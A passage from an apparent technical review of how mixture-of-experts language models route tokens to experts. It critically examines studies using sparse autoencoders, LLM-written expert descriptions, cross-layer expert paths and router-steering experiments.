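Vocabulary alone could explain these scores. GloVe, an older method that gives each word a fixed vector regardless of context, averaged 45.9 on the same tasks, compared with 42.1 to 44.0 for the routing weights of the three models with the prompt. The current token can't explain them, because the prompt makes every text end in the same token. Any difference in routing there must come from earlier text, through attention. That difference could still mostly reflect which words the text contained and not what they meant together. Testing pairs such as "the dog bit the man" and "the man bit the dog", which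 use the same words but differ in meaning, would distinguish these possibilities.

In the DeepSeekMoE experiment, averaging the routing weights over all tokens, instead of using only the last token's, lowered the score from 61.2 to 46.0, so including more tokens is not always better. Averaging reduces chance variation, but common words such as "the" make up much of the average, while attention has already gathered content from the whole sentence at the last token.

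### Routing at the start of an answer

Chen and colleagues' study of recurring markers also relied on a fixed token, the marker that the model was about to emit. The experts that ran just before the marker differed between mathematics problems in a Qwen model and between levels of reasoning effort in gpt-oss. However, the token that the router received at that point was not always the same.

The researchers then asked whether routing reveals which answer the model will give. They sampled 64 solutions to each problem and compared the routing of two solutions by weighted Jaccard similarity:

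WJ(u, v) = Σₑ min(uₑ, vₑ) / Σₑ max(uₑ, vₑ)

Here uₑ and vₑ are the average weights of expert e in the two solutions. For each solution, they found the one with the most similar routing and checked whether it reached the same final answer. They corrected the share of matches p for the share b expected by chance:

A = (p − b) / (1 − b)

If half of all pairs share an answer and 80% of nearest neighbours do, A is 0.6. In eight models, A was highest for a 16-token window starting at the marker before the final answer. It reached 0.86 on GPQA, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions, and 0.59 and 0.54 on two mathematics competitions. Windows from random places in the solution scored no better than chance.

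Vocabulary could explain most of this result, because the 16 tokens usually include the answer itself. Two solutions that both choose option C contain the same letter, so a router that responded only to tokens would route that letter the same way in both. This may be why the score was highest for multiple-choice questions.

Routing at the marker alone also scored above chance, though lower. The model had not yet written the final answer at that point, so this score is better evidence that earlier text affects the routing. But a solution often states its result just before the marker, so the router may be responding to that result.

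From the 64 solutions, Chen and colleagues chose the one whose routing in the 16-token window was closest to that of its ten nearest neighbours. The chosen solution was right 73.9% of the time on mathematics and science questions, compared with 73.6% for a majority vote over the written answers. We would expect such similar results if routing in this window mainly reflects the answer's tokens.

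## Explaining routing decisions through interpretable features

The experiments so far measure how closely routing follows a property that a researcher chose in advance, such as the token, its position or the topic. Researchers can instead train a network to find the properties that the hidden vector represents, then calculate how much each one adds to an expert's score. The calculation is easy because the router is linear, but finding the right properties is harder.

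### Sparse autoencoders

A single entry of a hidden vector rarely has a clear meaning. The usual explanation is superposition, in which a model represents more properties than its vectors have dimensions by using overlapping directions, one for each property. The overlap causes little interference as long as only a few properties are present at once.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a network that learns to recover those directions. Its encoder turns a hidden vector h into a long list of activations, nearly all of them zero, and its decoder rebuilds the vector from the others:

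a = TopK(A(h − c) + u)

ĥ = c + Σₙ aₙ dₙ

Here A, u and c are learned, TopK sets all but the largest activations to zero, and dₙ is the learned direction of feature n. Training makes the rebuilt vector ĥ as close to h as possible, but it does not specify what any feature should mean. To interpret a feature, a person or a language model reads the texts on which it is most active. For example, feature 84536 at layer 12 of gpt-oss-20b is active on "diode", "resistor" and "rectifier".

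Lasy and colleagues trained SAEs for OLMoE with 32,768 features, of which at most 32 are active for each token. For gpt-oss-20b they used public SAEs with 131,072 features, of which about 64 or 128 are active. The rebuilt vector ĥ never matches the original vector h exactly, and the difference e = h − ĥ is the reconstruction error. In OLMoE this error amounted to 0.7% of the variance at layer 3 and 21.8% at layer 15.

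### Splitting a routing margin into contributions

An expert's routing margin is its logit minus that of a rival, the expert with the k-th highest logit among the others. If i is the expert and j the rival, the margin is (wᵢ − wⱼ) · h. Replacing h by its SAE features and the error gives

mᵢ = (wᵢ − wⱼ) · c + Σₙ aₙ (wᵢ − wⱼ) · dₙ + (wᵢ − wⱼ) · e

Each active feature therefore contributes separately to the margin. Suppose the token is "import" and a feature for Python code has an activation of 2. Its direction has a dot product of 0.25 with wᵢ and −0.15 with wⱼ, so the feature adds 0.5 to expert i's logit and subtracts 0.3 from expert j's. Its contribution to the margin is 2 × (0.25 + 0.15) = 0.8. Suppose also that two other features are active and the constant term is zero.

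| Part of the hidden vector | Contribution to the margin | Margin without it |
|---|---|---|
| Feature for the token "import" | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Feature for Python code | 0.8 | −0.2 |
| Feature for citations | −0.4 | 1.0 |
| Reconstruction error | −0.1 | 0.7 |
| Total | 0.6 | |

The margin is positive, so the layer selects the expert. Without the code feature, the margin would be −0.2 and the layer would not select the expert. Without the token feature, the margin would be 0.3 and the layer would still select it. Both features support the choice, but only the code feature is necessary for it. Whether the code feature is necessary depends on the other features. If the citation feature were absent, the margin would be 1.0, and removing the code feature would leave 0.2, enough to keep the expert.

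The "margin without it" column is calculated against the same rival, but removing a feature may change which expert that is. Suppose k is 2, expert i has a logit of 2.0, and the others have 1.9, 1.4 and 1.3. The rival is the second-highest of the others, at 1.4. Removing the code feature lowers expert i to 1.5 and raises the rival to 1.7, which gives the −0.2 in the table. But if the removal also lowers the leading competitor from 1.9 to 1.2, the expert at 1.3 becomes the rival. Expert i then has a margin of 0.2 and stays selected.

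The error term can also affect routing more than its size suggests. Unexplained variance is averaged over the whole hidden vector, but the router reads only a few directions, where the error may be larger or smaller. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) handles the same problem in tracing how one feature affects another by keeping the error as a separate term, so the contributions still add up exactly.

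A feature affects the choice of experts only through the router-visible part of its direction, however active it is. All 131,072 features of gpt-oss-20b must act through at most 32 dimensions, so the router can't distinguish most of them. Many features with unrelated meanings must have similar router-visible parts.

### How RouterInterp works

RouterInterp, the method of Lasy and colleagues, uses these contributions to write a description of each expert. It begins by estimating what removing each feature would do to the expert's margin:

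cᵢₙ = aₙ dₙ · ∇mᵢ

The gradient ∇mᵢ records how the margin changes with each entry of the vector. For a purely linear router it equals wᵢ − wⱼ, and the formula gives the contribution from the previous section. The method ignores negative contributions and compares the average on tokens that go to the expert with the average on tokens that do not:

Sᵢₙ = average of cᵢₙ when the layer selects expert i − average of cᵢₙ when it does not

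Suppose the code feature contributes 0.8 whenever it is active, which is on 10% of the expert's tokens and 1% of all others. Its score is 0.08 − 0.008 = 0.072. A feature that contributes 2.0 but is active on 0.1% of the expert's tokens, and never elsewhere, scores 0.002. The ranking therefore favours common features, and a rare feature may be left off the list even if it determines the routing of every token on which it is active.

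Next, RouterInterp assigns each feature to at most one expert, preferring the one for which it scores highest, and keeps the top 45 for each expert. This makes the experts' descriptions more distinct but removes information, because a Python feature that scores high for three experts can appear in only one of their lists. Together, the lists for 32 experts in gpt-oss-20b cover only 1.1% of the features in the dictionary, and those for 64 experts in OLMoE cover 8.8%.

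For each feature on an expert's list, the method then collects two sets of short passages in which the feature is active. The layer selects the expert in one set but not in the other. A language model, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5, reads the two sets for all 45 features and writes a single description of when the layer selects the expert. It is instructed to merge features that show the same pattern, keep different patterns separate, and describe the context as well as the token. Having both sets helps it describe the context. For example, if parentheses activate a feature everywhere but the layer selects the expert only for those after a function name, the model can see that difference by comparing the two sets.

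One description, of expert 2 at layer 12 of gpt-oss-20b, lists words for injuries such as "bruised" and "blister", technical and structured writing, the endings of brand names, and electronic components. The injuries and the components are specific enough to test, but technical and structured writing is a much vaguer category. It includes code, mathematics, legal citations, medical terms and punctuation, although the instructions warn against catch-all phrases such as "technical text".

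A second language model, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, scores the description on new passages. For each expert, it receives 15 passages with the expert's tokens highlighted and 85 passages in which the layer never selected the expert, with random tokens highlighted. It rates from 0 to 4 how well any highlighted token fits the description in its context, and a rating of 2 or more counts as a prediction that the expert was active. The explanation score is the F1 of these predictions.

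The negative passages may make this test easier than it looks. If each token had an independent one-in-eight chance of being routed to an expert, only 1.4% of 32-token passages would never use that expert. Such passages are therefore unusual, and because neighbouring tokens tend to share experts, they probably come from different kinds of text than the passages that do use it. A scorer could do well by recognising the kind of text, even if it couldn't tell which tokens in a passage go to the expert.

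### How well the features predict routing

Lasy and colleagues also tested the features without written descriptions. For each expert, they trained a logistic regression on about a million tokens to predict from the active SAE features whether the router would select that expert. They compared this with two classifiers given equally sparse inputs, one with the largest entries of the raw hidden vector and one with its largest principal components.

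| Model and layer | SAE features | Largest entries | Principal components | Variance the SAE leaves unexplained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMoE, layer 11 | 0.740 | 0.666 | 0.680 | 6.4% |
| gpt-oss-20b, layer 4 | 0.569 | 0.519 | 0.544 | 3.7% |
| gpt-oss-20b, layer 8 | 0.702 | 0.638 | 0.623 | 7.7% |
| gpt-oss-20b, layer 12 | 0.730 | 0.586 | 0.536 | 13.7% |
| gpt-oss-20b, layer 16 | 0.439 | 0.559 | 0.494 | 19.1% |
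| gpt-oss-20b, layer 20 | 0.789 | 0.630 | 0.366 | 11.7% |

The first three score columns give macro-F1. Always answering "selected" would score 0.22. The SAE features were the best predictors in five of the six cases. At layer 12 of gpt-oss-20b, they also did far better than the token lookup table, which scored about 0.30.

These scores compare ways of summarising the hidden vector in a few numbers. A linear classifier that saw the router's whole input could be almost perfect, so the scores are not close to the limit. The comparison also favours the SAE somewhat. There are many more ways to choose 128 features out of 131,072 than 128 entries out of 2,880, so the pattern of active features can hold up to about 1,460 bits, against about 750 for the pattern of entries. Repeating the test with a random dictionary of the same size could show whether it matters that the features are learned, or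 only that there are so many of them.

At layer 16, the SAE features did worse than both alternatives. A sparser SAE, with 64 active features, scored 0.297, below the token table's 0.343. Lasy and colleagues think the cause is poor reconstruction, since the SAEs leave the most variance unexplained at this layer. Consistent with this, going from 64 to 128 active features reduced the unexplained share from 23.2% to 19.1% and raised the score by 0.14.

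But they also describe reconstruction quality and prediction as correlated across layers, which the table does little to support. The best reconstruction is at layer 4, where prediction is second worst. Over the five layers of gpt-oss-20b, the rank correlation between unexplained variance and prediction is only −0.1. Something else about layer 16 or its SAE could be responsible.

Predicting routing well takes many features. At layer 20, the score rose from 0.28 with one active feature per token to 0.62 with eight, 0.75 with 32 and 0.79 with 128. At layer 4, using 16 features per token was still worse than using the token table, and using 32 was slightly better. Lasy and colleagues take this as a sign that routing depends on several distinct concepts. It could equally mean that the SAE splits one concept into many features. For example, predicting when tokens go to an expert devoted to mathematics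 might require separate features for equations, theorems, variables and proofs.

### How good the written explanations are

Lasy and colleagues compared RouterInterp with descriptions based on other evidence. The table gives mean explanation scores over the layers they tested.

| Evidence behind the explanation | gpt-oss-20b | OLMoE |
|---|---|---|
| List of the expert's 100 most common tokens, with no written description | 0.30 | 0.34 |
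| Common pairs of tokens | 0.42 | |
| Passages in which the layer selects the expert | 0.42 | |
| Passages in which the expert's output is largest | 0.38 | 0.31 |
| Passages grouped by SAE feature (RouterInterp) | 0.49 | 0.60 |

Always answering "yes" would score 0.26, so the token list is barely better than no explanation. RouterInterp scores about 65% higher than the token list in gpt-oss-20b. (Lasy and colleagues reported 57% in their ICML abstract.) RouterInterp had the highest score at every layer of both models.

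A score of 0.49 still leaves many errors. The version with 64 active features averaged a precision of 0.47 and a recall of 0.64. For a typical expert, the scorer found about ten of the 15 test passages that used the expert and wrongly flagged about 11 of the other 85. Descriptions based on token pairs were narrower, with a recall of 0.59 and a precision of 0.39. Those based on whole passages were too broad, with a recall of 0.81 and a precision of 0.30.

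Lasy and colleagues credit the SAE features for the improvement. But grouping by feature also gives the explainer more varied examples and leads to longer descriptions, which might help even if the groups were based on something else. A useful control would be to cluster the expert's tokens by their hidden vectors, without an SAE, and give the explainer the same number of examples from each cluster. Going from 25 to 45 features per expert made the descriptions about 90 tokens longer and raised the score by about 0.03.

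The explanation scores also don't follow the prediction scores. With 128 active features, the explanations scored lowest at layer 20 (0.448), where the features predicted routing best, and second highest at layer 16 (0.516), where the features predicted it worst. The rank correlation between the two scores over the five layers is −0.9, but only −0.2 for the sparser SAEs. Five layers are too few to establish that the scores move in opposite directions, but a high explanation score evidently doesn't prove that the features account for the routing. Lasy and colleagues suggest that the two language models hide the effect of a poor SAE, for instance because the explainer can find a pattern in the example passages even when the features are bad.

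In a small check of the scorer, which is a language model, two people judged 150 examples from 25 experts at layer 12 of gpt-oss-20b. They agreed with each other on 81% and with the scorer on 86%. Much of this agreement would occur by chance, because most examples are negative. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement (0 is chance, 1 is perfect), was 0.49 between the two people and 0.60 between the people and the scorer. The scorer therefore applies the descriptions about as consistently as a person would. The check doesn't test whether the descriptions are useful to people or true of the router.

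### Do experts handle unrelated features?

Many of the descriptions combine subjects with no obvious connection. For example, one expert handles both C preprocessor directives and spices and herbs. Lasy and colleagues argue that this is normal because text contains far more fine-grained categories than a layer has experts, so each expert must take several. Their superposed specialisation hypothesis is that these categories are unrelated, in contrast to what they call the domain specialisation hypothesis, in which an expert takes related categories that together form a domain such as medicine.

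They give two reasons to expect the second. One is that two features can interfere with each other inside an expert only if both are active on the same token. Features of the same subject are often active together, but features for injuries and circuit diagrams rarely are, so an expert can store separate procedures for them with little interference.

The other reason is load balancing over small batches, which spreads each subject across all the experts. But an expert's share need not be a random mixture. An expert could handle the punctuation of every subject, for example, which would be a single coherent job.

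To test the hypotheses, Lasy and colleagues took the 20 highest-ranked features of each expert and had a language model describe each feature. They sorted all the descriptions into about 50 clusters by similarity of meaning, then counted how many clusters each expert's features fell into. The average was 10.8 at layer 15 of OLMoE and 11.3 at layer 20 of gpt-oss-20b. They expected a count of 1 under domain specialisation and a count near 20 under superposed specialisation. If 20 features fell at random into 50 equally large clusters, the average would be

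50 × (1 − (49/50)²⁰) ≈ 16.6

The results are far above 1, which Lasy and colleagues take as evidence for superposed specialisation. But the rival hypothesis need not predict a count as low as 1. With 50 clusters for all of language, a domain such as programming could easily cover a dozen, including separate clusters for web pages, error messages and comments. If an expert's 20 features were drawn at random from only 14 or 15 of the 50 clusters, they would fall into about 11 on average, as observed. The experts therefore seem considerably more coherent than chance, though much less coherent than a single narrow topic.

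How much more coherent the experts look than chance depends on the random baseline, which assumes clusters of equal size. If half of all features belonged to one large cluster, such as punctuation in technical text, and the rest were spread evenly over the other 49, random features would fall into only about 10 clusters, and the experts would look no more coherent than chance. Shuffling the features between experts and counting the clusters again would give the correct baseline.

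Exclusive assignment probably raises the count. If three experts all respond to the same 20 programming features, each gets only about seven of them, and features that matter less to it fill the rest of its list. This makes the expert look more varied than it is. The count also weights every feature equally, so an expert selected 80% of the time for programming and otherwise for ten minor subjects would look just as mixed as one selected equally often for each subject. Repeating the test without exclusive assignment and weighting each feature by its attribution score would address both problems.

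Their other evidence is ambiguous in the same way. Most experts in gpt-oss-20b show only weak preferences for particular subsets of the Pile. This is evidence against experts specializing in broad subjects, but not against their having coherent grammatical roles.

### Evidence from what experts write

Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SAE Interprets MoE*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion about Qwen3-30B-A3B. They trained SAEs on the output of the mixture-of-experts layer instead of its input. That output is a weighted sum of what the selected experts produce, and the encoder is linear up to the step that removes small activations. Each feature's activation is therefore a constant plus one contribution from each selected expert:

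aₙ = uₙ + Σⱼ gⱼ (Aₙ · yⱼ)

Here yⱼ is the output of expert j, gⱼ is its weight, and Aₙ and uₙ are the encoder's weights and constant for feature n. Zhuo and colleagues calculated each expert's average share of the positive contributions and counted an expert as dominating a feature if its share was at least 20%.

In the three layers studied, 57% to 62% of the roughly one million features had exactly one dominant expert, and more than a third of expert pairs had no dominated feature in common. Based on a language model's descriptions of the features at layer 30, most experts concentrated on a few themes. Expert 50 dominated features for Java and Android, expert 57 for web page code, and expert 93 for geography and weather. The experts fell into 11 domains, the largest being code, mathematics and text formatting.

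This has some bearing on routing, because an expert contributes only when the layer selects it. An expert with an average share of 20% must run on at least 20% of the tokens that activate the feature, whereas an average expert processes 6.25% of tokens. But the direction of cause is unclear, because the SAE's input is the layer's output. The feature may be active because the expert ran, and it may represent something the expert added that was not in the router's input.

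The geometry of the experts may also explain part of the separation. Each expert in Google's Gemma 4 26B-A4B has only 704 neurons, so it can write to at most 704 of the 2,816 dimensions of the hidden vector, as Bistras and Johnson (2026) point out in *The Router Already Knows*. If experts write to different subspaces, an SAE will tend to learn separate features for each expert, even when their functions are similar. But this can't explain why one expert's features are all about Java.

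The coherence of the themes is harder to judge. At layer 30 an expert dominates about 9,000 features on average, and Zhuo and colleagues summarise them in word clouds of the most frequent words. An expert with 7,000 features about Java and 2,000 about unrelated subjects would look like a Java expert. The two studies also differ in the model, the number of experts per layer (128 against 32 and 64) and whether experts can share features. Applying both methods to the same layer would show which of these differences matters.

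Bistras and Johnson tested a design that could help. It gives each expert its own small dictionary of 512 features, so it doesn't need exclusive assignment. At one layer of Gemma 4, these dictionaries explained 51.8% of the variance in the experts' outputs, compared with 38.7% when the researchers shuffled which dictionary each expert used for every text. They suggest using such dictionaries to test the superposed specialisation hypothesis, but they haven't yet examined what the features mean.

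### Experts as specialists in narrow tasks

Herbst and colleagues described whole experts directly, without SAEs. For each expert, they found the tokens on which it had the greatest effect, measured as the length of its output vector times its routing weight. They gave Google's language model Gemini 3 Flash Preview 20 of the top passages, along with the words that the expert's output made more likely, and had it write a label of 3 to 12 words. They then used the same model to test whether the label fitted ten further passages from the expert and ten from other experts in the layer.

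Most labels had an F1 above 0.8 in OLMoE, Qwen3-30B-A3B and ERNIE-4.5-21B-A3B. Herbst and colleagues conclude that experts specialise in narrow tasks rather than in broad subjects or single tokens. For example, expert 17 in the last layer of OLMoE closes brackets in the typesetting language LaTeX, and expert 59 in the second-to-last layer completes terms from role-playing games.

In the second case, the router mostly sends the expert ordinary words such as "and", "of" and "into", in passages about games. On the paper's specialisation scale from 0 to 1, the tokens the expert receives score only 0.10, while the words it promotes score 0.42. So the label fits the words the expert promotes better than the tokens it receives. If the label is right about when the expert runs, the router must be responding to context at those connecting words, since the words themselves occur in all kinds of text.

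The F1 above 0.8 from Herbst and colleagues cannot be compared directly with RouterInterp's 0.49 to 0.60, because they used equal numbers of positive and negative passages. Always answering "yes" scores 0.67 on their test and 0.26 on RouterInterp's. If a description leads the scorer to accept 90% of the positive passages and 20% of the negative ones, its F1 is 0.86 with ten passages of each kind but 0.59 with 15 positive and 85 negative passages.

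The two studies also used different passages. Herbst and colleagues drew both the examples for the label and the positive test cases from the 40 passages with the greatest effect, out of about 62,500. Lasy and colleagues tested on passages in which the layer selected the expert at all, and they told their scorer to reject a match based only on a shared word or subject. They also tested Herbst and colleagues' labelling method under these conditions, and it scored 0.38 in gpt-oss-20b and 0.31 in OLMoE, where 19% of the labels were so narrow that they scored exactly zero.

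An expert could therefore have one clear task on the tokens where it has the most influence and many other tasks elsewhere. Herbst and colleagues report failures that fit this pattern. Expert 5 in layer 11 of OLMoE was labelled as completing common abbreviations, and 11 of the 20 passages contained "i.e.". It also completed words such as "jungle" and "Answers", along with file paths and web addresses. Predictions based on the label identified only 30% of the expert's test passages, though none were false positives. Other failures don't fit this pattern. One label limited an expert in Qwen3-30B-A3B to philosophical, legal or logical propositions, but the expert had a broader, still coherent role, responding to explanations and reasoning on any subject.

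They also tested their labels on new sentences, generated for 30 experts in OLMoE. Each sentence contained a word that should activate the expert and a second word that the expert should then promote. In most cases the expert was among the eight largest contributors to the second word. Only eight experts run for each token, so this means little more than that the layer selected the expert, but that is still useful evidence that the labels predict routing. The control is less convincing because the layer did not select the expert in 80% of cases on sentences written for other experts, and an average OLMoE expert is not selected for 87.5% of tokens anyway.

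### From describing an expert to explaining one decision

A good description of an expert doesn't explain why the layer selected it for a particular token. Expert 2 at layer 12 of gpt-oss-20b handles injuries, technical writing, brand names and electronic components. If it processes a comma in a legal citation, that description suggests a reason, but the layer may send many similar commas to other experts. To explain this one choice, we have to identify the rival expert and give the contributions that put expert 2 ahead of it, as in the worked example. The explanation may differ from the description, since expert 2 might win because of a feature that isn't among its 45 or because some feature suppressed its rival.

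The published SAEs can't provide a complete list of contributions for these decisions. They read the residual stream before a layer's attention, while the router, as *Expert Selections In MoE Models Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text* describes it for gpt-oss-20b, reads the normalised stream after attention and adds a bias for each expert. If r is the divisor that the normalisation applies and wᵢ includes its learned gains, the margin is

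mᵢ = (wᵢ − wⱼ) · (c + Σₙ aₙ dₙ + e + attention) / r + bᵢ − bⱼ

If the features, the error and the biases add 0.1 to the margin in the worked example and attention adds 0.5, most of the margin comes from what attention has just copied from earlier tokens, perhaps from a line that identifies the text as Python. Explaining that part would require tracing it back to features of those earlier tokens. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* traces effects between features in this way, but its method leaves out how features change the attention pattern. Training an SAE directly on the router's input would be simpler and would give an exact sum for each decision, but it wouldn't show where the features came from.

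The mismatch can't explain the failure at layer 16, because the classifiers that did better there read the same stream from before attention.

RouterInterp also estimates the effect of removing a feature, but does not actually remove it. Lasy and colleagues acknowledge that the estimate ignores reconstruction error and the possibility that a different expert becomes the closest competitor. A direct test would subtract the feature from the hidden vector, run the router again and count how often the expert is no longer selected, compared with subtracting a random vector of the same length. The features predict routing well and plausibly cause it, but nobody has yet shown how often a single feature decides the outcome.

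Lasy and colleagues also consider the possibility that explanations should focus on the sequence of experts a token visits, which may be easier to interpret, rather than on single experts. Ye and colleagues make this their main claim.

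## Sequences of experts across layers, and what forcing them changes

In gpt-oss-20b, we can infer little about a token from which of a layer's 32 experts scored highest for it. In a sample of 10 million tokens, each expert scores highest for about 312,000 on average. But across nine consecutive layers, there are 32⁹, or about 35 trillion, possible sequences of top experts. If the choices were random, only one or two pairs of tokens in the whole sample would share a sequence. Tokens that share one therefore probably have something in common.

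### How coarse choices become specific

Suppose one expert at layer 8 handles dates and spices, and one at layer 9 handles dates and surnames. The tokens routed to both are then mostly dates. Ye and colleagues argue that routing works this way in general. They describe experts as polysemantic (each responds to unrelated things) but the paths tokens take through them as monosemantic (each responds to one kind of thing). They think this happens because the router-visible component changes from layer to layer, so each layer sorts tokens by a different criterion.

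Expert choices at neighbouring layers still overlap a good deal. In *Path-Constrained Mixture-of-Experts*, Gu, Likhomanenko and colleagues (2026) studied a model with 24 layers of 16 experts and matched each expert with the one in the next layer that tended to process the same tokens. A token's top experts at two neighbouring layers were a matched pair 62% of the time, compared with about 6% if the choices were unrelated. At that rate, each further layer adds at most 2.4 bits of information about the token, instead of the 4 bits that a free choice among 16 experts could add.

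Some of this specificity would appear even with random routers, because a linear router gives similar scores to similar hidden vectors and so would tend to put those tokens on the same path. If the tokens on a path share a meaning, that is therefore evidence that the hidden vectors represent that meaning, but it doesn't show that training gave the path a purpose.

Comparing a path with a single expert is also unfair, because the expert's 312,000 tokens will look more mixed than a path's few dozen under almost any way of sorting tokens. A fairer comparison would use equally small groups formed in another way, such as by the full set of experts chosen at one layer, an option Lasy and colleagues mention. In gpt-oss-20b, there are 35,960 possible sets, so the choice of set can carry about 15 bits, as much as the top experts at three layers combined.

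### Path clusters in three languages

Ye and colleagues recorded the top expert at layers 8 to 16 of gpt-oss-20b for about 10 million tokens of English, Chinese and Spanish web text, then grouped the tokens with identical paths. One group contained "overseas" and two Chinese words with the same meaning, 海外 and 境外. Another had "cholesterol", "sugar", the Chinese term for blood lipids and the Spanish "grasa" (fat). A third had Adidas, McDonald and the Chinese name for Lenovo. Token identity can't explain groups like these, but they fit the finding by Bandarkar and colleagues that middle layers route translations similarly.

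It is unclear how typical these groups are. Ye and colleagues describe them as representative of thousands of others, but don't report what share of tokens belongs to such a group. Five thousand groups of 20 tokens would make up only 1% of the sample.

The share could well be low. In the model that Gu and colleagues studied, 7.18 million tokens took 6.26 million different paths through all 24 layers, so at least 74% of the tokens had a path that no other token took. Nine-layer paths would coincide more often. A sample of 7 million tokens can use only a tiny fraction of the roughly 10²⁹ possible paths, so Gu and colleagues' conclusion that tokens cluster into a small fraction of them is true, but it would hold however the tokens were routed. The entropy of the observed paths was 22.2 bits, close to the 22.8 bits that a sample of this size would give if every path were different.

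Some paths specialised, for example in punctuation, people's names or verbs such as "said" and "explained". These are groups of similar tokens, so routers that responded mainly to the token could also produce this specialisation.

To find the source of the clusters in gpt-oss-20b, Ye and colleagues separately clustered the router-visible component, the router-blind component and the full hidden vector. At each layer, they sorted the tokens into 32 clusters, matching the number of experts, using k-means, which puts nearby vectors together. Tokens in the same cluster at all nine layers formed a group. The researchers sampled 100 groups from each of the three clusterings, discarded the roughly 5% that an automated scorer rated uninterpretable, and counted the distinct vocabulary items among ten tokens from each remaining group.

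| What they clustered | Distinct vocabulary items per ten tokens |
|---|---|
| Visible component | 4.3 |
| Blind component | 1.1 |
| Full hidden vector | 1.4 |

Groups based on the blind component or the full vector mostly repeat one token, while groups based on the visible component bring different tokens together. This is evidence that middle-layer routers respond to more than the token itself. But each vocabulary item in the visible groups still appears more than twice per ten tokens on average, so surface form also matters.

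Part of the difference may arise because the blind component has many more dimensions that could separate one vocabulary item from another. Broader groups would also contain more distinct tokens, and the comparison doesn't match groups for size. Here too, 32 random directions would be a useful control.

### Three uses of the colon

A colon can separate hours from minutes, as in "09:30", introduce a data type, as in "a: int", or introduce a list. Ye and colleagues had language models write texts with colons in these three roles, then plotted the top experts for 500 colons through all 48 layers of Qwen3-30B-A3B. The three uses followed visibly different paths.

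The difference must come from context, but the plot can't show which part. A colon in a clock time follows a digit, and one in a type annotation follows a name in code. A router that responded only to the previous token, or only to whether the text was code, would also separate the two colons. Comparing "9:30" with the ratio "9:1" would remove both differences.

A single expert may also be specific to one use. Herbst and colleagues labelled an expert in layer 7 of OLMoE as handling colons and line breaks that separate list items, but their labels describe only the tokens on which an expert has the greatest effect.

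### Forcing tokens onto a path

The clusters and the colon plot are evidence about what leads a token onto a path. *What MoE Routing Controls* (Athmaram, Rao and Ma, 2026) instead examines how the experts on a path affect the model's output. Its experiments override the router in Qwen3-30B-A3B, so they can't show what the router reads.

They built each path from example tokens. For religion, they took words such as "prayer" and "scripture" and found the expert that most often came first at each layer. While the model generated text, they added a constant s to that expert's logit:

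z̃ᵢ = zᵢ + s for the target expert, and z̃ᵢ = zᵢ for all others

The layer then selected the top eight as usual, so the target expert ran alongside seven that the router had chosen. In most experiments, s was 8 and the bias was applied at layers 16 to 31. The control applied the same bias to one random expert per layer.

In the first test, Athmaram and colleagues used prompts that ended in a type-annotation colon and forced the clock-time path at layers 8 to 39. The share of digits in the generated text rose from 0.087 in the unmodified model to 0.792, about a ninefold increase. They report a 44-fold increase because they compare against a random path, which lowered the share to 0.018.

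The model wrote strings such as "188108824081", which are not clock times. The experts on this path may just promote digits, which usually follow a colon in a clock time. If so, the path may relate more to what comes next than to the colon's role as a time separator.

In the second test, they built a religion path from Chinese words and forced it on 60 neutral English prompts, such as "Let me tell you about". The probability of English religious words rose to 7.1 times its level under a random path. For a second list of words they had not used to build the path, it rose to 12.4 times. Because the path came from Chinese words, the experts can't just have promoted the tokens that defined it. But the generated text hardly changed. A money path raised the probability of money words by a factor of 3.6, but they made up only about 1% of the text, no more than with a random path.

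Athmaram and colleagues suggest that digits appeared in the text because each one makes another more likely. When they forced the path for only the first four of 12 generated tokens, the digit share still reached 60%. If every token counts equally, about 40% of the other eight must have been digits even if all of the first four were. That is far above the normal 8.5%, so earlier digits did make later ones more likely.

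They did not test whether religious words lack this property, and there may be a simpler explanation. The religion path raised the probability of a religious word from about 0.12% to 0.83% per token. That is about one in 120 tokens, so the model would rarely write the first one. The clock-time path, by contrast, raised the probability of a clock-time token to about 46%. Putting a religious word in the text and checking whether more follow could separate the two explanations.

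### Choosing an expert or giving it more weight

A bias of 8 gets an expert selected and also multiplies its term in the softmax by e⁸, or almost 3,000. An expert whose logit was 3 below those of the seven others would end up 5 above them, with a weight of e⁵/(e⁵ + 7), or about 0.95. Athmaram and colleagues measured an average weight of about 0.96, compared with 0.42 for an expert that ranks first without the bias. The other seven share the remaining 4%, so the model relies almost entirely on one expert at each of these layers.

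This extra weight strengthens the effect. At s = 6 the target expert already ranked first in every affected layer, but raising s to 8 increased the probability of a clock-time token from 0.139 to 0.457. When the researchers set the religion experts' weight to 0.42, religious words were 3.45 times as likely as in the unmodified model, but the effect disappeared at 0.125, an equal share among eight experts.

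Random experts did not raise the probability of religious words above its normal level at any weight tested, so weight alone doesn't explain the results. The religion path also had a larger effect than experts matched to its own by how often they run or by the size of their output. The choice of expert therefore determines the direction of the change, and the expert's weight determines the size.

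### Concepts and models where steering failed

Steering had a strong effect for only two of the nine concepts, religion and money. It had a weak effect for law, which did not extend to that concept's second word list. It had no reliable effect for medicine, nature, food, travel, emotion or time, and the researchers could not steer the output's language either. Neither the distinctiveness nor the rarity of a concept's words predicted whether steering worked.

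The increase in religious words was also only partly specific to the religion path. The nature path lowered the probability of nature words but raised the log-odds of religious words by 1.67, which multiplies their odds by more than five. The religion path multiplied the odds of religious words by about 13. Religious words may therefore be easy to promote with many different experts, though the religion path still had the strongest effect.

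Results on other models were weaker. The researchers expected steering to work best in models where each concept has its own path, and tested this with six concepts.

| Model | Concepts with their own path | Religious words, relative to a random path |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 6 of 6 | 7.1 times |
| OLMoE | 6 of 6 | 1.3 times |
| Qwen1.5-MoE | 3 of 6 | 3.2 times |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 5 of 6 | 0.2 times |

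The table doesn't support Athmaram and colleagues' claim that steering followed the expected pattern. Qwen1.5-MoE has the fewest separate paths and the second-largest effect, while OLMoE has six separate paths and almost no effect. In DeepSeek-V2-Lite, steering made religious words five times less likely than they were under a random path.

OLMoE's results partly reflect how it calculates expert weights. The selected experts' weights don't sum to one, so the bias raised their total from about 0.4 to 0.98. With the total held at its normal level, the clock-time path raised the digit share from 0.04 to 0.28, but the religion path still did not make religious words more likely than in the unmodified model.

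Forcing a path shows what its experts can do, but not whether the model normally depends on them. In a first test of this, Athmaram and colleagues removed one expert on a concept's path that the router had selected without forcing. This did not reliably make the expected answers less likely than removing a comparable expert did. Other experts may have compensated, and nobody has yet removed a whole path.

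### Does use predict importance?

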